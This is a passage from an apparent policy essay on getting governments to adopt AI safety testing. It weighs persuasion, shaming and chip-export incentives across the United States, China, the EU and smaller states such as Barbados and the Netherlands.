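The current American administration has shown little sign of caring about the groups that wrote these texts, and seems to take more notice of its own companies and of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions behind the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign. In September Trump had instead brought together executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

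Beijing appears to care more about the United Nations and developing countries. 青原 attacks governments that bypass the UN to form club-like "small circles" and ignore the demands of the Global South. The essay also praises a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as China's response to those countries. This resembles Johnston's account of China limiting its nuclear tests partly because non-Western governments had condemned them. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan may therefore be the most useful countries on the September list for influencing Beijing. Terman's research on shaming also suggests that Beijing would find their criticism harder to dismiss than Washington's.

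So far such countries have mostly asked for access to AI rather than for safety obligations. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said in Barbados that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants did urge support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also wanted shared regional pools of computing power. China can win approval from these countries by supplying models and chips, whether or not it tests the models.

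Governments can avoid disapproval more easily because AI governance is spread across many forums. Tallberg and colleagues describe it as a set of overlapping arrangements with no central institution. A government that dislikes one declaration can sign another and still present itself as responsible.

### Chips, technology exports and the European market

Material pressure works only if a government gains something by complying, as with nuclear sanctions. Most existing measures offer nothing in return for safer conduct.

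The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to hold back its military, so China would not get the chips by testing its models more carefully. In December 2025 Trump agreed to relax the controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. An earlier American rule came closer to making access depend on conduct. It would have given data-centre operators around the world easier access to chips if they met security standards, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

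China has started to develop its own AI export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft rules from October that cover 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft regulates which technologies leave China, and the article describes no rule that makes an export depend on how the buyer, or China itself, handles safety.

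Access to the European market is the exception, because the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules and make it withdraw its model. That pressure falls on companies, and it reaches governments only if the companies lobby them for similar rules at home. A developer that already must meet European requirements might prefer its domestic rivals to face the same costs, but it might equally ask its government to press the EU for weaker rules. European law also does little about a model that a company or an army uses only at home.

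Governments could attach safety conditions to chip exports. Suppose the United States offered to license chips to Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, and China valued the chips at 80 and the secrecy it would lose at 50. China would accept if it trusted the offer. If it saw only an even chance that Washington would keep the bargain, the chips would be worth 40 to it and it would refuse. Smuggling and better Chinese chips would also lower the value of the offer.

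The existing chip export controls may make persuasion harder. 青原 blames repeated unilateral export controls, among other things, for a loss of trust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. China has an interest in making this argument, since it wants the chips. Still, in the experiments on crowding out, penalties backfired most when they plainly served whoever imposed them, and Chinese officials have good reason to see the chip controls that way.

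### Prospects for the United States, China and smaller states

The United States is the hardest state to pressure from outside. No other state can penalize it heavily without suffering badly in return, and isolation has not deterred it under Trump. Persuasion has the best prospects there, because within weeks of a demonstrated threat to American systems, the administration adopted a policy it would once have rejected. If that pattern holds, evidence of what models can do to the United States will be more effective than appeals to international duty. Such evidence will also tend to produce rules that protect Americans first.

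China has shown more signs than the United States of caring about its image, so acculturation has a better chance of working there, provided that developing countries begin to ask for safety as well as access. The case for material incentives is also strong in principle, because China wants chips that only the United States and its allies can supply in quantity, and they could offer these on condition that China keeps its safety obligations. But China would have to believe the American promise, and four years of shifting export controls have not made such promises more credible.

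Smaller states are the most likely to sign, and acculturation probably explains much of their willingness, since their leaders sign alongside their peers. But a testing rule requires little of a country with no frontier developer. Rewards could get these states to do more. The regional computing pools proposed in Barbados would let donors require recipients to test models and report incidents, as European organizations once required applicants to adopt laws on minorities. Mottley's insistence on countries' "own terms" suggests that such conditions would be unwelcome.

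A few smaller states have more power than their size suggests. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call, and it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has restricted sales of these machines to China, largely at American urging, but has not tied sales to anyone's conduct on AI safety. Doing so against American wishes would risk retaliation from an ally it depends on for defence.

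The United States and China might also agree directly with each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to a UN Security Council meeting in September that governments begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also proposed ways for states to verify compliance. Neither country would give up much by accepting such a ban, so it would be a weak test of their commitment, but it could give inspectors and officials some practice in checking each other's claims.

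On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. An agreement between the two countries would fit the situation in the table of payoffs, where each side is willing to test if it can see that the other does. Neither side has yet explained how it would let the other see whether it is testing.
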